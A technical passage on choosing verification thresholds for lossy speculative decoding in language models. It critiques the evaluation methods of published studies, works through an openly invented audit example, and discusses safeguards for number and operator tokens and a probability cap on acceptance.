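Yoon and colleagues' faster threshold is the one with the best F1 score on held-out tokens. F1 gives false acceptances and false rejections equal weight, although only a false acceptance leaves an error in the text. On MMLU, their stricter threshold kept 39% of the faster threshold's gain in accepted tokens, with about a quarter of its accuracy loss.

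Sun and colleagues set limits on the loss of accuracy and report a speedup for each limit, but some of their settings exceed the limit. With the smaller Llama pair, the 1.33-fold speedup listed under the 2.5% limit came with a loss of 3.1 points of accuracy, and the 1.60-fold speedup listed under the 5% limit came with a loss of 5.4. The accuracies also match those in their main speed test, so they seem to have used the same questions to choose the settings and to score them. Doing so makes the chosen settings look better than they are.

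The procedure below uses labelled swaps from an audit instead:

| Step | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|
| 1. Set a limit on the false-acceptance rate for each type of swap | Proposal |
| 2. Run the decoder at several thresholds and measure accepted length and speed | Tested in all three studies that varied the threshold |
| 3. Plot accepted length against both error rates | Proposal; the published plots use accuracy |
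| 4. For each type, choose the most lenient threshold within the limit | Proposal |
| 5. Use only the exact rule for numbers and operators | Proposal |
| 6. Use only the exact rule where the target model is confident | Tested by Sun and colleagues, with no measurable benefit |
| 7. Check new swaps and whole answers for each task and pair of models | Tested for accuracy, but not for swaps |

Here is an invented example, in which the verifier accepts tokens that score above the threshold. The error rates in the first row come from the invented audit in the previous section:

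| Threshold | Accepted length | False rejections, all types | False acceptances: nouns, verbs, adjectives | False acceptances: articles, determiners, modal verbs | False acceptances: numbers, units, operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 12% | 14% | 21% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 11.0 | 25% | 6% | 12% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 9.8 | 50% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

Suppose the limits are 10% for nouns, verbs and adjectives; 5% for articles, determiners and modal verbs; and 1% for numbers, units and operators. The first group can use a threshold of 0.7, and the second needs 0.9. No threshold is strict enough for the third, so those tokens should go through the exact rule alone. A single threshold of 0.9 would slow the decoder and still exceed the limit for numbers. Separate thresholds are practical because a program can usually tell which group a swap belongs to from the drafted token and the target model's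 first choice.

The limit should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval. By the 3/*n* rule, the auditor needs about 300 meaning-changing number swaps, all rejected, to show that the verifier accepts fewer than 1% of them. The auditor also needs a new log after changing the threshold, because the decoder will keep different tokens, which changes the later text.

Before any of this, a developer should check whether raising the threshold makes the judge accept more tokens or fewer. According to the printed rule, SelfJudge accepts tokens that score above the threshold, so raising it should shorten the accepted drafts. But in Yoon and colleagues' tests with the 70-billion-parameter model, raising it from 0.28 to 0.5 lengthened the accepted drafts from 10.6 to 12.5 tokens on GSM8K. The code may therefore score how harmful a token is, which would also fit the puzzling cutoff for their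 training labels. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* has the same mismatch between its printed rule and its AutoJudge results.

The larger model's results also show why one benchmark isn't enough for choosing the threshold. On GSM8K, accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 94.0% at all three thresholds, compared with 93.0% for the exact rule. On MMLU, it fell from 80.6% with the exact rule to 77.2% at the most lenient threshold.

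### Safeguards for risky tokens

Using the exact rule for numbers, units and operators slows decoding only slightly if such swaps are rare. In the invented audit, they make up 100 of the 10,000 accepted swaps but 30 of the 115 wrong ones. Excluding them lowers the false-acceptance rate from 15.0% to 11.1%. Doing the same for articles, determiners and modal verbs lowers it to 5.9%, and the decoder keeps 95% of the swaps it accepted before.

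The list should include "not" and number words such as "half" and "twice". Wrong numbers can still get through. If the verifier accepts "total" where the target model would have written "remaining", the target model may then write the total, and that number will pass the exact rule because it now matches the target model's own output.

JuDi's safeguard for confident predictions has had little effect so far. In Sun and colleagues' tests on 400 GSM8K questions, JuDi at a threshold of 0.8 scored 83.1% with the safeguard and 84.4% without it. AutoJudge at its most lenient setting scored 80.8% with it and 80.4% without it. Both differences are well within what chance could produce.

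There is better evidence for capping how often a token can appear. Leviathan and colleagues proposed accepting a drafted token with probability min(1, *p*(x)/(ℓ · *q*(x))), where ℓ is between 0 and 1. An overrated token then appears with probability at most *p*(x)/ℓ. With ℓ = 0.2, a token that the target model would write once in 1,000 times can appear at most five times in 1,000.

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* tested the cap on coding problems by adding it to a method that blends the two models' probabilities. With the cap, the method solved 75% to 76% of the problems at every setting, about the same as the exact rule. A version without the cap solved 50% to 66%. The cap also removed most of the speed gain: the method averaged 5.5 to 5.6 accepted tokens per check, compared with 5.5 for the exact rule.

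Using the cap to limit a trained judge's acceptances is another proposal, since the study didn't combine the two. The cap would keep a judge from often accepting tokens that the target model gives a very low probability, but it wouldn't prevent the change from "March" to "May" in the bridge example, where the target model gives "May" a probability of 0.30.
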